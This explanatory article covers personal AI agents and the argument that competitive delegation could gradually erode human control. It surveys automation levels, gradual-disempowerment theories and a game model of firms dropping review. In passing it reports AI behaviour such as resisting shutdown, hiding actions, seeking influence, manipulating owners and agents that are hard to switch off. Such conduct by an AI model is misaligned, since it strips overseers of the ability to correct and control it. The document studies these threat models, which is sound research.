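# Delegating decisions to personal AI agents and the loss of human control

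## What personal AI agents are and what it means to delegate a decision

A personal AI agent is an AI system that takes actions for one person or organisation, using their accounts and data. It answers mail, books and pays for travel, fills in forms and negotiates bills. The person or organisation it acts for is called the principal, the term lawyers and economists use for anyone who authorises another to act in their name. Several large companies began selling such agents to the public in 2026, which strengthened an existing worry. People who benefit from letting an agent decide may let it decide more and more, until humans have little control over those decisions, even though nobody chose to weaken that control.

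The idea of a software agent is much older than today's products. *Reckoning with AI Agents*, Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert's summary of a symposium at Balliol College, Oxford, in the summer of 2025, cites a 1995 definition by Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, in which an agent acts by itself, communicates with other agents, responds to changes around it and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. The speakers at Balliol treated agency as a matter of degree, since even a thermostat meets a little of this definition and a self-driving car meets much more of it. They used four dimensions from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel: how independently a system acts, how many effects it has and how significant they are, how complicated its goals are, and how wide a range of tasks it can do. The owner of a personal agent largely determines the size of its effects by choosing which accounts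 to connect, since an agent cannot empty a bank account it has no access to.

### How an agent works

A chatbot and an agent can run on the same language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. In *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, Ortutay (2026) explains that a chatbot helps with the wording of an email, while an agent can in theory receive a colleague's message, work out a reply and send it.

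Developers turn a model into an agent by surrounding it with other software. They give it tools, which are functions it can call to search the web, read a calendar or make a payment, and credentials that let those tools work on the principal's accounts. They also give it memory, which consists of stored notes about the principal and earlier work that the software loads back into the model's input when they seem relevant. They then run the whole system in a loop.

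In rough outline, the loop starts when the software sends the model a goal, some notes from memory and a list of available tools. The model returns a request, such as a search of the inbox for the word "renewal". The software runs the search, adds the results to the text and sends everything back to the model, which produces the next request. This continues until the model signals that the task is complete, reaches a limit or needs something from the principal. Nobody gives new instructions between steps, so a task of thirty steps contains thirty small decisions, all based on the one goal the principal wrote.

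Many websites offer no interface for outside programs, so newer agents operate a browser as a person would, by looking at the screen, moving the cursor and typing. Anthropic gave its models this ability in 2024. A schedule or an incoming message can also start the agent's loop without any action from the principal. SpaceXAI's *Designing Grok Bot for a world of persistent agents* (2026) describes a deliberate move from the chat session, which ends when the conversation stops, to an agent that persists beyond any session and starts work without a prompt.

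### From OpenClaw to the hosted agents

A single Austrian developer, Peter Steinberger, created OpenClaw, the product that made such agents popular. He published it in November 2025 as Warelay, and after several changes of name it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. It is free and open-source, and it runs on the user's own machine. The user chooses a language model from an outside supplier, such as Anthropic's Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's models, and gives orders through a messaging service such as Signal or Telegram. Folders of written instructions, which the project calls skills, describe how to carry out particular jobs. OpenClaw differed from earlier assistants in its reach. According to The Week's *Muse*, it has free use of the user's computer and apps. It was also demanding to use, because users had to install it, maintain it and understand the risks of the permissions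 they gave it.

The agents that followed in the summer and autumn of 2026 removed that labour by running on a cloud computer managed by the company. On 11 August, SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI), launched Grok Bot, a team of agents for office work that can pass jobs to one another. According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok Bot* (2026), they finish jobs from start to end and "only come back when something needs your approval". The Indian Express' *Elon Musk's answer to Claude Cowork* credits Grok Bot jointly to SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor, and dates the breakthrough of this kind of agent to OpenClaw.

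Instinct, from a San Francisco start-up called Spear Street Technology, drew wide attention the same month. It has almost no interface beyond text messages and phone calls. International Business Times' *AI Assistant Startup Instinct Rockets to $2.5 Billion Valuation in Weeks* describes it, too, as a successor to OpenClaw, more polished and made for consumers.

Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September and in Britain in late November. Muse is the agent aimed most directly at the general public, free for most uses and available through WhatsApp. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that turns a goal into a plan, works on the plan while the app is closed, and returns to the user when something changes or when it needs approval, as it does before sending an email or buying something. OpenAI announced Dots on 29 September. Digital Trends' *OpenAI's Dots are always-on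 agents* (2026) explains that each dot runs on the company's GPT-6 Astra model, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and does background research through read-only connections when it has no assignment.

### Who owns a personal agent

The person whose accounts an agent uses is naturally called its "owner", but what that person controls depends on the agent. Someone who runs OpenClaw has the software and its memory files and can swap one model for another, though a supplier usually controls the model itself. Someone who uses Muse or Dots has the accounts and the money, and bears the consequences. The company controls the rest, which includes choosing and replacing the model, setting the agent's default behavior, and writing the terms.

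Meta can train its AI models on people's interactions with Muse unless they opt out. The Week reports that Meta also plans eventually to take a small fee on everything people buy through Muse. The fee would give Meta an interest in the agent buying something even when its principal might be better off buying nothing, though this is not evidence that Muse steers anyone's purchases. Libero Quotidiano's *Instinct, l'IA che ti fa da assistente personale* (2026) describes a user who disconnected the assistant Instinct from a Google account and received a summary of the account's emails some hours later. Instinct's terms allow the company to keep using data that it indexed before the user disconnected a service. The company has since revised its terms in response to privacy concerns, but the episode shows that a principal who withdraws an agent's access may not get back the data it has already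 collected.

Users keep some control: they choose which services to connect, and they can let Muse read email without letting it send any. Meta also plans a version in which only the user holds the key to the data, so that the company could not read it, but the model and the defaults would still be Meta's. The owner of an agent in this market is best understood as a principal who sets permissions and bears the results. Delegating to a hosted agent is therefore unusual, because the company can change how the agent behaves without the user doing anything. Other companies can also restrict the agent. Amazon has blocked Muse from its site, saying that the agent did not identify itself when it browsed for users.

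### The decision loop and the person's place in it

Delegating a decision to an agent means giving it the authority to decide and act, not only to advise. We can judge how much authority someone has given away by their position in the decision loop, the repeated cycle of observing the situation, deciding, acting, and checking the result. Someone in the loop approves each action before it happens, someone on the loop watches and can interrupt, and someone out of the loop neither approves nor supervises the agent's actions.

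Engineers had a finer scale long before these phrases became common. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up in 1978 in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of underwater vehicles that a distant operator could not steer moment by moment. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated it in 2000 in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. The table paraphrases their ten levels. The last column matches the levels to the later phrases, though some of the matches are loose.

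| Level | What the computer does | Where the person stands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Decides and acts, with advice |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Decides and acts, with advice |
| 4 | Recommends one option | Decides and acts, with advice |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | On the loop |
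| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | On the loop, if there is still time to undo the action |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Out of the loop, unless the person asks |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides everything and disregards the person | Out of the loop |

The 2000 paper also divides the work into four functions (gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level of automation. This division matters more for personal agents than the ladder itself. An agent that asks permission before every purchase looks like a level 5 system, but it may have gathered and analysed all the information without anyone watching. The principal then approves the last step without having seen the earlier ones.

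One agent can also operate at different levels for different actions. Dots lets users write rules that sort actions into those the agent may take alone, those that need approval and those it may not take. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) reduces the older ten-level scale to three arrangements, according to who takes the initiative. An Advisor proposes and the human can refuse; a Coach waits for the human to propose and then criticises; a Delegate acts on the human's behalf. The Coach does not fit easily on the older scale, which assumes that the machine either stays silent or comes up with the options. As a Coach, a capable model can be useful without being given the decision.

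### One insurance policy, four arrangements

According to The Week, Muse can look for better deals on things such as home insurance and bargain with the provider. Home insurance is a good test case because renewing it is a dull yearly task that matters a great deal if the house floods. Suppose a householder near a river pays £420 a year and her insurer asks £510 for the next.

When the agent only gives advice, it reads the renewal letter, collects quotes and reports that a rival insurer charges £395, but with a larger excess (the part of any claim that the customer pays) and no flood cover. The householder considers the risk of the river flooding and buys the policy she prefers. She may take the agent's advice every year, but nothing is bought until she acts.

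If the agent needs her approval, it fills in the rival's application, stops at the payment page and sends a prompt to her phone asking whether to switch and save £115. How much of the decision is still hers depends on what the prompt shows and whether she reads it. If the missing flood cover is mentioned two screens further down and she taps yes on the train without reading that far, she was in the loop, but the agent made the decision to go without flood cover.

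Under supervision, the agent tells her it will switch insurers on Friday unless she objects, or it switches and tells her the same day, so her silence now counts as consent. In Britain a customer can normally cancel a new home insurance policy within fourteen days, so she can undo the switch even if she is told afterwards, provided her old insurer will take her back at the old price.

Full delegation replaces all this with a standing instruction to keep the house insured at a sensible cost. The agent renews or switches the policy and answers insurers' questions about past claims and building work from its memory. After five years, the householder could not name her insurer. She can cut off the agent's access in a minute, but choosing a policy herself would take much longer, because she would have to work out what the agent has told insurers on her behalf and relearn how to compare policies.

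Discussions of AI agents often conflate three things that have happened to her: she handed over a task, stopped reviewing it, and lost the ability to take it back without unreasonable difficulty. These need not happen together. A householder who delegates everything but reads the policy each March is still reviewing the task. If she taps yes without reading, she has stopped reviewing, even though on paper she delegated very little. Reversibility, the practical ability to return a decision to people, depends on what she remembers, what records she has, and whether insurers still deal with customers who turn up in person, all of which are outside the agent's settings.

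### Meaningful human control and its passive loss

If a person can approve a decision without really judging it, having a human in the loop is a poor measure of control. According to Simon and colleagues, speakers at the Balliol symposium observed that rigidly insisting on a human in the loop also often defeats the purpose of having an agent, since much of its usefulness comes from its autonomy. The speakers pointed to meaningful human control, an idea from the debate over autonomous weapons, under which people keep genuine oversight and can intervene even while a system acts with some independence.

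Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the idea its best-known philosophical form in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts of its surroundings, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts did. The second, tracing, requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and its possible effects, and who appreciates that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

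Neither condition requires anyone to approve each action. An insurance agent that runs for years without a prompt could satisfy both, if it would refuse a cheap policy without flood cover because its principal lives by a river, and if she or someone else understood it well enough to answer for the result. The woman on the train approved the purchase but met neither condition. The account therefore allows delegation on a large scale, but tracking is hard to verify from outside, because an agent that considers flood risk and one that considers only price will buy the same policy whenever the cheapest one includes flood cover. Tracing is especially difficult for hosted agents, because the company's engineers know the model, the householder knows her house, and possibly nobody knows enough about both.

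People can lose this kind of control without any machine resisting. The *International AI Safety Report*, written by a large panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this passive loss of control. Its first full edition, published in January 2025, distinguishes it from active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive scenarios, people delegate important decisions to AI systems whose choices are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they stop overseeing because they trust the systems and nothing obliges them to check. This could happen even if every agent did exactly what its principal asked. One woman's house insurance is not important enough to meet the definition. The kind of loss the panel had in mind would require many principals, or decisions with much larger stakes.

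### The claim in four links

The claim that personal agents lead to a loss of human control depends on four linked claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. Owners gain by delegating. The agent saves time or money, or gets better terms than its owner would have got, so each owner has a private reason to extend its authority.

2. Review lapses. While the agent performs well, checking takes attention and turns up little. Owners approve without reading, switch the prompts off, or stop looking at the record of what it did.

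3. Rivals must follow. Those who keep a person in the process lose time, money or customers to those who do not. The Week imagines a persistent customer who sends a company six enquiries a day and an agent that sends 600; a company that has staff answer each one by hand will struggle. Inattention plays no part in this link. A firm may know exactly what it gives up by dropping human review, and drop it anyway.

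4. The change becomes hard to reverse. Skills fade, staff move on, and the firms on the other side of each transaction rebuild their procedures around agents. Any single owner can still take a decision back, at a price that rises as more of the others delegate.

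## The argument that competition pushes people out of decisions

Of the four links, only the claim about rivals explains how a private habit becomes a social problem. A householder who stops reading her insurance policies mainly harms herself, and she can start reading them again next year. But if firms that keep people in their decisions lose business to firms that don't, owners will end up taking people out of decisions however careful they try to be.

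*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives a short and complete version of the argument. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI before joining Meta, the maker of Muse, to lead its AI work. Most of their paper sets out a national strategy of deterring rival states, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthening the economy and the armed forces. The argument appears in a passage on what they call the erosion of control, and its four premises are roughly as follows.

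1. AI systems come to guide decisions faster and more cheaply than people can, and whoever refuses to rely on them falls behind competitors who do.
2. Once AI sets the pace, people need more AI to keep up, so delegation spreads from emails to projects, and then to whole departments and supply chains.
3. People lose the skills they would need to take charge again.
4. Essential services come to depend on the systems so heavily that switching them off would cut off people's livelihoods.

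They conclude that people end up with a marginal role in their own economy while AI systems hold effective control. People hand over authority in small steps that each save time or money, so no system has to seize it. Hendrycks and colleagues apply the same reasoning to armies, arguing that a government that took AI out of its defences would be outmatched.

The argument is not backed by measurements, and parts of it are weaker than they look. Human review puts a firm at a disadvantage only when it costs more than the mistakes it catches. A bank that lets an agent approve loans without review gains speed, but it loses far more than it gained if the agent lends to people who cannot repay. The passage also compares AI to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without immense harm. But people still run the grid even though they depend on it completely. Engineers balance its load, and regulators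 set its charges. Dependence on AI would likewise become a loss of control only if people also lost the means to direct it.

### What does the pushing

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) base much of their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* on cost. A human expert takes years to train and cannot be copied, whereas a firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers pay taxes and minimum wages for people, and almost nothing comparable for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job soon also have little reason to train anyone for it, so skills can start to disappear before AI is good enough to do the job. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. They expect strict human oversight to put companies at a significant disadvantage, possibly making them uncompetitive. This is a forecast, and they give no example of a company that lost its market this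 way.

"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, gave its name to the thesis that people lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them in its institutions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need human work. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. Governments depend on taxpayers, and on soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does this work, people lose the leverage that came from being needed, even if they can still vote. They compare the result to states that are funded by oil revenue and are therefore less accountable to their citizens.

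Speed matters most in Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025). Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, writes about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so his argument applies less directly to today's agents. He defines meaningful human control as the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. Jack Clark of Anthropic describes an analogy from the paper in his newsletter, Import AI. A chief executive runs at one-fiftieth of the speed of his company, so ten working weeks pass at the firm during each of his working days. His staff mean well, but they have customers waiting, and they soon find ways to work around him. In an earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre predicted that people would "lose (or cede) control" to AI. "Cede" fits the executive better,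 because his staff work around him without rebelling.

The analogy holds only if the company cannot wait. A home insurance renewal allows several weeks, enough time for a person working at one-fiftieth of an agent's speed to read the policy. Speed pushes people out only where delay is expensive, as in automated trading.

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, describes a process that could work even if no owner ever decided to drop a review. Evolution by natural selection requires a population whose members differ, whose later versions resemble earlier ones, and whose variants spread at different rates. AI agents could meet all three conditions, since developers adapt old systems into new ones and buyers adopt some more than others. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how a trait spreads and contains no reference to biology. If the trait passes on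 unchanged, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the number of copies each variant leaves, and a bar marks an average.

Suppose that half the agents in a trade wait for a person's approval and half do not. Those that do not wait leave 1.2 copies each, while the others leave one, because their owners win more business. If an agent without approval counts as 1 and an agent with approval as 0, the covariance between this value and the number of copies is 0.05, and the average number of copies is 1.1. Dividing the covariance by the average gives the change in the share of agents acting without approval, which rises from 50% to about 54.5% in one round and reaches 86% after ten. The numbers are invented, but they show how selection can raise this share without anyone changing their mind about approval, because firms that keep the review grow more slowly.

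Hendrycks also tells a story in which people do change their minds. Overseers check an AI's work carefully at first, then drop the checks after months or years without a correction. A company that used to give its advertising system detailed descriptions finds it can just ask for a new campaign based on past successes. Vaguer goals require wider powers, so the company gives the system access to bank accounts and authority to hire and fire. Some firms replace "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law", which gives their agents more options than those of scrupulous rivals.

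Breeders have selected dogs for thousands of years and mostly got animals that obey, so selection need not produce agents that work against people. Buyers will favour obedient agents wherever they can recognise obedience. Hendrycks partly anticipates this reply by listing merely appearing useful among the traits that help an AI spread. The disagreement is therefore about how much owners can see of what their agents do, and owners who have stopped reviewing see very little. His historical evidence concerns developers more than owners. Programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue followed rules that people could inspect, and researchers gave up much of that transparency because deep learning performed better. This shows that competition can make people accept systems they do not understand, but not that it makes them stop checking the results.

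Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, had described a related problem in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). Machine learning is good at pursuing measurable goals, but much of what people want is hard to measure. For example, it is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to make a city safer. As AI gets better at pursuing the measurable version, competition rewards those who use it, and the results drift away from what people wanted. A personal agent looking for home insurance can easily measure a saving of £115, but the value of flood cover remains uncertain until there is a flood. Christiano also described how training could produce systems that seek influence for themselves, which could end in a sudden breakdown.

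### Whether the AI has to be misaligned

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that the people it serves do not want. Most of the familiar accounts of AI catastrophe depend on a misaligned system, but several versions of the competition argument do not.

| Work | Main pressure on people | Must the AI be misaligned? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Optimisation of what people can measure, then selection for influence | Partly: it pursues a stand-in for what people want, and later seeks influence |
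| Hendrycks | Selection among competing agents | Not at the start, but selection then favours agents that are |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Cost and competition, across markets, culture and states | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Cost and speed, then the growing complexity of what AI runs | No |
| Aguirre | Speed and complexity, with economic pressure to delegate | No, though misalignment would make control harder still |

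Hendrycks uses the word "selfish" very broadly. An AI that automates a job and leaves someone unemployed often counts as selfish in his sense, whatever its goals. Under that definition, selecting for useful AI is partly selecting for selfish AI, so some of his conclusion follows from the wording. The more worrying part, about deception and the pursuit of power, also depends on the claim that such behaviour helps agents to spread. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks and two colleagues, restates the argument and adds that AI systems could become embedded in society in ways people cannot reverse.

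If people can lose control without any AI being misaligned, making agents more reliable will not remove the danger and may bring it closer. When an agent never loses its owner's money, she has a reason to stop checking its decisions, and her competitors have a reason to buy the same product. Kulveit and colleagues accept that each AI system might follow its instructions while society drifts away from what people want. Better alignment would still prevent many other harms, including those caused by an AI resisting the people it acts for.

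### What individual ownership changes

These accounts are mainly about companies and governments. Zvi Mowshowitz extends the argument to individuals in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), saying that a person whose rivals use superintelligence may have to use it too or lose. But a household won't go bankrupt if it reads its own mail instead of leaving it to an agent, so the pressure on individuals must have another source.

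One source of pressure to delegate is competition for scarce things. Suppose forty people want the same flat, and ten of them have agents that reply within a second of the advertisement appearing. If the landlord reads only the first ten replies, the other thirty people have no chance of getting the flat. Pressure can also come from the other party to a transaction. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2023 paper by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, in which automated companies prefer to deal with one another because they can close deals faster. A supplier may charge customers extra to speak to a person, or stop offering the option.

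When individuals own their AI agents, nobody decides to remove people from decisions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk that involves many agents and has no single defining event. Society would therefore manage much of the risk late, through how it absorbs AI and looks after the people AI displaces. A ministry that has handed benefit decisions to a machine can take them back by issuing an order, but ten million owners cannot act together this way. An owner who goes back to deciding alone bears the whole disadvantage without changing anyone else's behaviour. Kulveit and colleagues draw on work by Allan Dafoe, who argued in 2015 that competition can constrain large-scale outcomes even while each participant remains free, for a time, to act differently.

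But some agents are hosted by companies such as Meta or OpenAI, which could presumably reverse a great deal of delegation by restoring approval prompts for all their users with one software update. These suppliers also face competition, because users annoyed by the prompts can move to another supplier. Individual ownership therefore shifts some of the competitive pressure from owners to suppliers. Suppliers are easier to regulate, though, because there are far fewer of them than owners.

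Spreading agents among many owners also has an advantage, since no single company or ruler directs all of them. Hendrycks describes the opposite arrangement in an optimistic scenario: one laboratory, run by trustworthy people, supplies nearly all human-level AI and makes it benevolent. He thinks this very unlikely, and few people would want to depend on it. Yet in his argument, having many owners makes competition worse, because people who customise their agents create the variation that selection acts on. Spreading agents widely therefore guards against a tyrant, but people who fear competition have reason to want fewer agents, under common rules.

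Owning an agent may also protect a person less than she expects. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They use the term relative disempowerment for a future in which people keep or even increase their wealth while their share of economic influence shrinks. An agent's owner could be well off in that future and still have little say over the combined effect of her agent's transactions.

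### The case that people stay in charge

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out the hopeful view in *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter he published in July 2025. In one future he described, a central authority directs superintelligence towards automating all valuable work, and people live on a share of its output. In the other, everyone has their own superintelligence and directs it towards what they value. He argued that progress has always come from individuals pursuing their own aims. He pointed out that most people two centuries ago farmed to survive, and that technology has since freed people to do other things.

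Zuckerberg's argument deserves serious consideration, even though he has a commercial interest in agents. People already lack full control over their affairs. They pay bills they could have contested and sign contracts they have not read, often because the company on the other side has lawyers and they have none. A tenant gains control by delegating to an agent that can read a lease as well as the landlord's lawyer. If everyone has such an agent, AI represents people in the economy more than it replaces them.

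Giving everyone an agent addresses the fear of concentrated power better than the fear of competition. If all forty applicants for the flat have agents, thirty-nine still miss out, and none of them can safely go back to applying by hand. Having an agent also doesn't ensure that a person will keep directing it.

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, proposes in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025) that agents could solve collective problems by bargaining on people's behalf. He builds on the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that people affected by one another's actions could bargain to an efficient result if their rights were clear and bargaining cost nothing. In practice, bargaining usually costs too much. Suppose a café would earn £60 from staying open late one night, and the noise would do £1 of harm to each of forty neighbours. If the neighbours have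 a right to quiet, the café could pay each of them £1.25 and still keep £10. Nobody will organise forty negotiations for £10, but the neighbours' personal agents could reach a deal with the café in seconds.

Krier wants the state to keep defining rights and setting limits that no bargain can override. Within those limits, he expects easier negotiation to let people settle many conflicts that they now either leave to a general rule or put up with. In the competition argument, firms might all prefer to keep human review if their rivals kept it too, so they could bargain for that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues include AI delegates that represent people faithfully and tools for collective bargaining among their own possible remedies.

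Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most thorough challenge to the premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing AI methods, building products and adopting those products, and they expect adoption to take decades where mistakes are serious. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because most of the gains came only after owners rebuilt the factories around them. Similarly, organisations must change their procedures, training and rules on who answers for mistakes before they can hand important decisions to AI.

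Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that control requires a person to approve every action. Audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic cut-offs can keep people in charge, and they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. Competition could encourage this control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be good business. Driverless cars fit their account. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and the company sold its driverless division in 2020. Cruise lost its permits in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis the following year. Waymo, which had expanded more cautiously, was still carrying passengers.

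A car crash is public, however, and people can usually tell which car caused it. An agent that buys slightly worse insurance for a million households causes no comparable event, so its developer is less likely to lose business. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, which is one of Hendrycks and colleagues' strongest examples. The rapid rise of personal agents in 2026 is some evidence against the prediction of slow adoption, but much depends on which decisions people delegate. User numbers don't distinguish someone who lets Muse book a restaurant from someone who gives it control of a pension.

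It is also uncertain how long institutions would have to respond. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A long plateau would give institutions time to catch up. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz takes "gradual" to mean slower than a sudden takeover, so the process might still be too fast for slow institutions.

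The newsletter Understanding AI offers another hopeful view, that AI will take over tactical decisions, such as those Waymo's cars already make from second to second, while people, including generals, continue to make strategic ones. A reader objected that this assumes a limit on how intelligent AI will become. Even if AI doesn't improve, people may not keep full control of strategic decisions, because a person who chooses a strategy from options that an agent has found and ranked has already delegated part of the choice.

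### Would a loyal agent warn its owner?

If agents become capable enough for these arguments to apply, they should also be able to recognize the danger. A loyal agent would tell its owner that she was losing a skill she might need, or that she had approved forty purchases without reading any of them. It could refuse to take on more authority until she had thought about it. On this view, people drift into harmful delegation because nobody points it out.

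The objection is strong where the owner's problem is her own inattention. A householder does not fall behind a competitor by taking time to read her insurance policy. Her agent could tell her that she has not looked at it for three years and suggest that she make this year's choice herself, with the agent acting as the Coach described earlier. If she does, she will understand the policy again after an evening's work.

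A firm under competitive pressure is in a different position, because even a loyal agent may advise it to drop human checks. Suppose staff at ten travel companies check every quotation before it goes out. One company drops the check, answers customers within a minute and begins to take business from the others. A loyal agent at one of the remaining nine might report that all ten would be better off if everyone kept checking, but that its principal will now lose customers by continuing. If those losses outweigh the mistakes that checking prevents, a loyal agent would recommend stopping. Advising otherwise would put the interests of the whole trade above those of its principal.

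An owner who hears the warning learns about the trap, but what she gains or loses by her choice stays the same. Payoff models, including one from RAND, give the exact conditions for such traps. The warning can still be useful, because ten owners who understand the problem could ask for a common rule, or their agents could negotiate one, as Krier suggests. The agreement would have to cover new companies and foreign ones, and each party would need to know that the others were keeping to it. That is hard to check, because an employee who clicks "approve" on 600 quotations a day produces the same records as one who reads them. If agents negotiated the rule, the owners would also be relying on them to negotiate limits on the use of agents, though the owners could read and sign the final agreement themselves.

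All of this assumes the agent is loyal to its user. A supplier that earns money when people use its agent, as Meta plans to do through its fee on Muse purchases, has little reason to recommend that they use it less. Hendrycks expects agents that are inconvenient to switch off to outlast those that are easy to remove. In Christiano's essay, wealthy investors end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing their money is changing the world. A legal duty of loyalty might reduce such conflicts of interest, but competition would still trap the travel companies.

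### When delegation becomes permanent

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the claim that people delegate a great deal from the claim that they can never take decisions back. The paper is a failure-mode analysis, which breaks a possible catastrophe into steps and looks for what could stop each one. It defines permanent disempowerment as the permanent loss of both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic means of restoring that influence. People could be healthy, numerous and prosperous and still be in that condition.

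Even widespread delegation does not meet this definition on its own. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people may still have effective rights to decide, ways to replace the system, and institutions able to revise the arrangement. They therefore distinguish how much influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will lose it for good. A society with little influence over its machines today might have a good chance of recovering it, and one that seems firmly in charge might be letting its last alternatives disappear.

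The householder near the river has given up most of her influence over her insurance, but she can still cancel the agent's access, find a broker and complain to a regulator. A travel company that has dismissed its checkers is in a worse position. It still has the right to restore the check, but that right is of limited use because the company would have to hire and train people while its rivals took its customers. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar gap in organisations that keep the authority to shut a system down but have no acceptable way to continue essential services without it.

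Permanent loss of control is also difficult to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that failure to recover within a limited period is not enough evidence, because a society that has not regained control after ten years might do so after thirty. Anyone claiming permanence has to explain why every realistic way of regaining control would remain unavailable. They are equally wary of assuming that institutions will adapt. Aviation and nuclear energy did develop effective safety rules, but institutions can improve and still fall further behind a technology that changes faster. Their framework assigns no probability to either outcome.

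Competition might prevent one owner from taking decisions back from AI agents alone, but a legislature might still be able to make all owners do so together, since a rule that binds every rival removes most of the penalty for obeying it. Kulveit and colleagues argue, however, that governments face the same pressures. States compete with other states, companies use their profits to influence policy, and citizens have less power to make demands when the state no longer needs their work and taxes. The researchers expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the more reason companies and countries have to evade it. The argument that the loss of control would be permanent depends on this claim about governments, and evidence that firms are dropping human review would not be enough to establish it.

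## Formal models of delegation and oversight

The ten travel companies that stop checking their quotations are in a trap only if the speed they gain matters more to them than the errors they miss. Formal models make such quantities explicit, so anyone can change one and see whether the conclusion still holds.

### A game with two firms

In an example with invented numbers, two firms use agents to serve a market worth 10. They split it 5–5 if both review their agents' decisions or neither does. A firm that drops review alone answers customers faster and takes 7, leaving 3 for its rival. Any firm that drops review loses 1 through errors that a person would have caught. It also reduces both firms' payoffs by 0.5 because customers lose some trust in the whole trade.

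| | Firm B reviews | Firm B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A reviews** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 2.5, B gets 5.5 |
| **Firm A drops review** | A gets 5.5, B gets 2.5 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If only one firm drops review, it sells 7, loses 1 to its own errors and 0.5 to the shared harm, and ends up with 5.5. Its rival sells 3, loses 0.5 to the shared harm, and ends up with 2.5. If both drop review, each sells 5, loses 1 to its own errors and suffers the shared harm twice, which leaves 3.

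If firm B reviews, firm A gets 5.5 by dropping review and 5 by keeping it. If B drops review, A gets 3 by dropping it too and 2.5 by keeping it. Dropping review is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning that A gets more by doing it whatever B does. B faces the same payoffs, so both firms drop review and get 3 each, although they would get 5 each if both kept it. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

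However, a firm gains only 0.5 by dropping review, because it gains 2 from speed but loses 1.5 through its own errors and its share of the harm. A charge above 0.5 on unreviewed decisions therefore makes keeping review the better choice. With a charge of 0.6, a firm that drops review alone gets 4.9, instead of the 5 it would get by keeping it. If its rival has already dropped review, the firm gets 2.4 by doing the same and 2.5 by keeping it. Both firms then keep review, and neither pays the charge. A tax could impose this charge, as could liability law that made firms pay for the harm, but both depend on telling real review from mere clicks.

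The trap also disappears if the speed advantage is lowered from 2 to below 1.5. At 1.4, a firm that is the only one to drop review takes 6.4 of the market but ends up with 4.9, so it does better by keeping its reviewers. Much of the dispute about competition and human control is about the size of these numbers, which will differ between trades.

Repetition also weakens the trap. If two firms interact every month and each can see whether the other still reviews, each can threaten to stop reviewing permanently if the other stops. The first to stop gains 0.5 once and then loses 2 in every later month, so stopping is worthwhile only if the firm values next month's income at less than a fifth of this month's. The threat fails if firms cannot see whether others review, or if there are a thousand firms and nobody knows which to punish.

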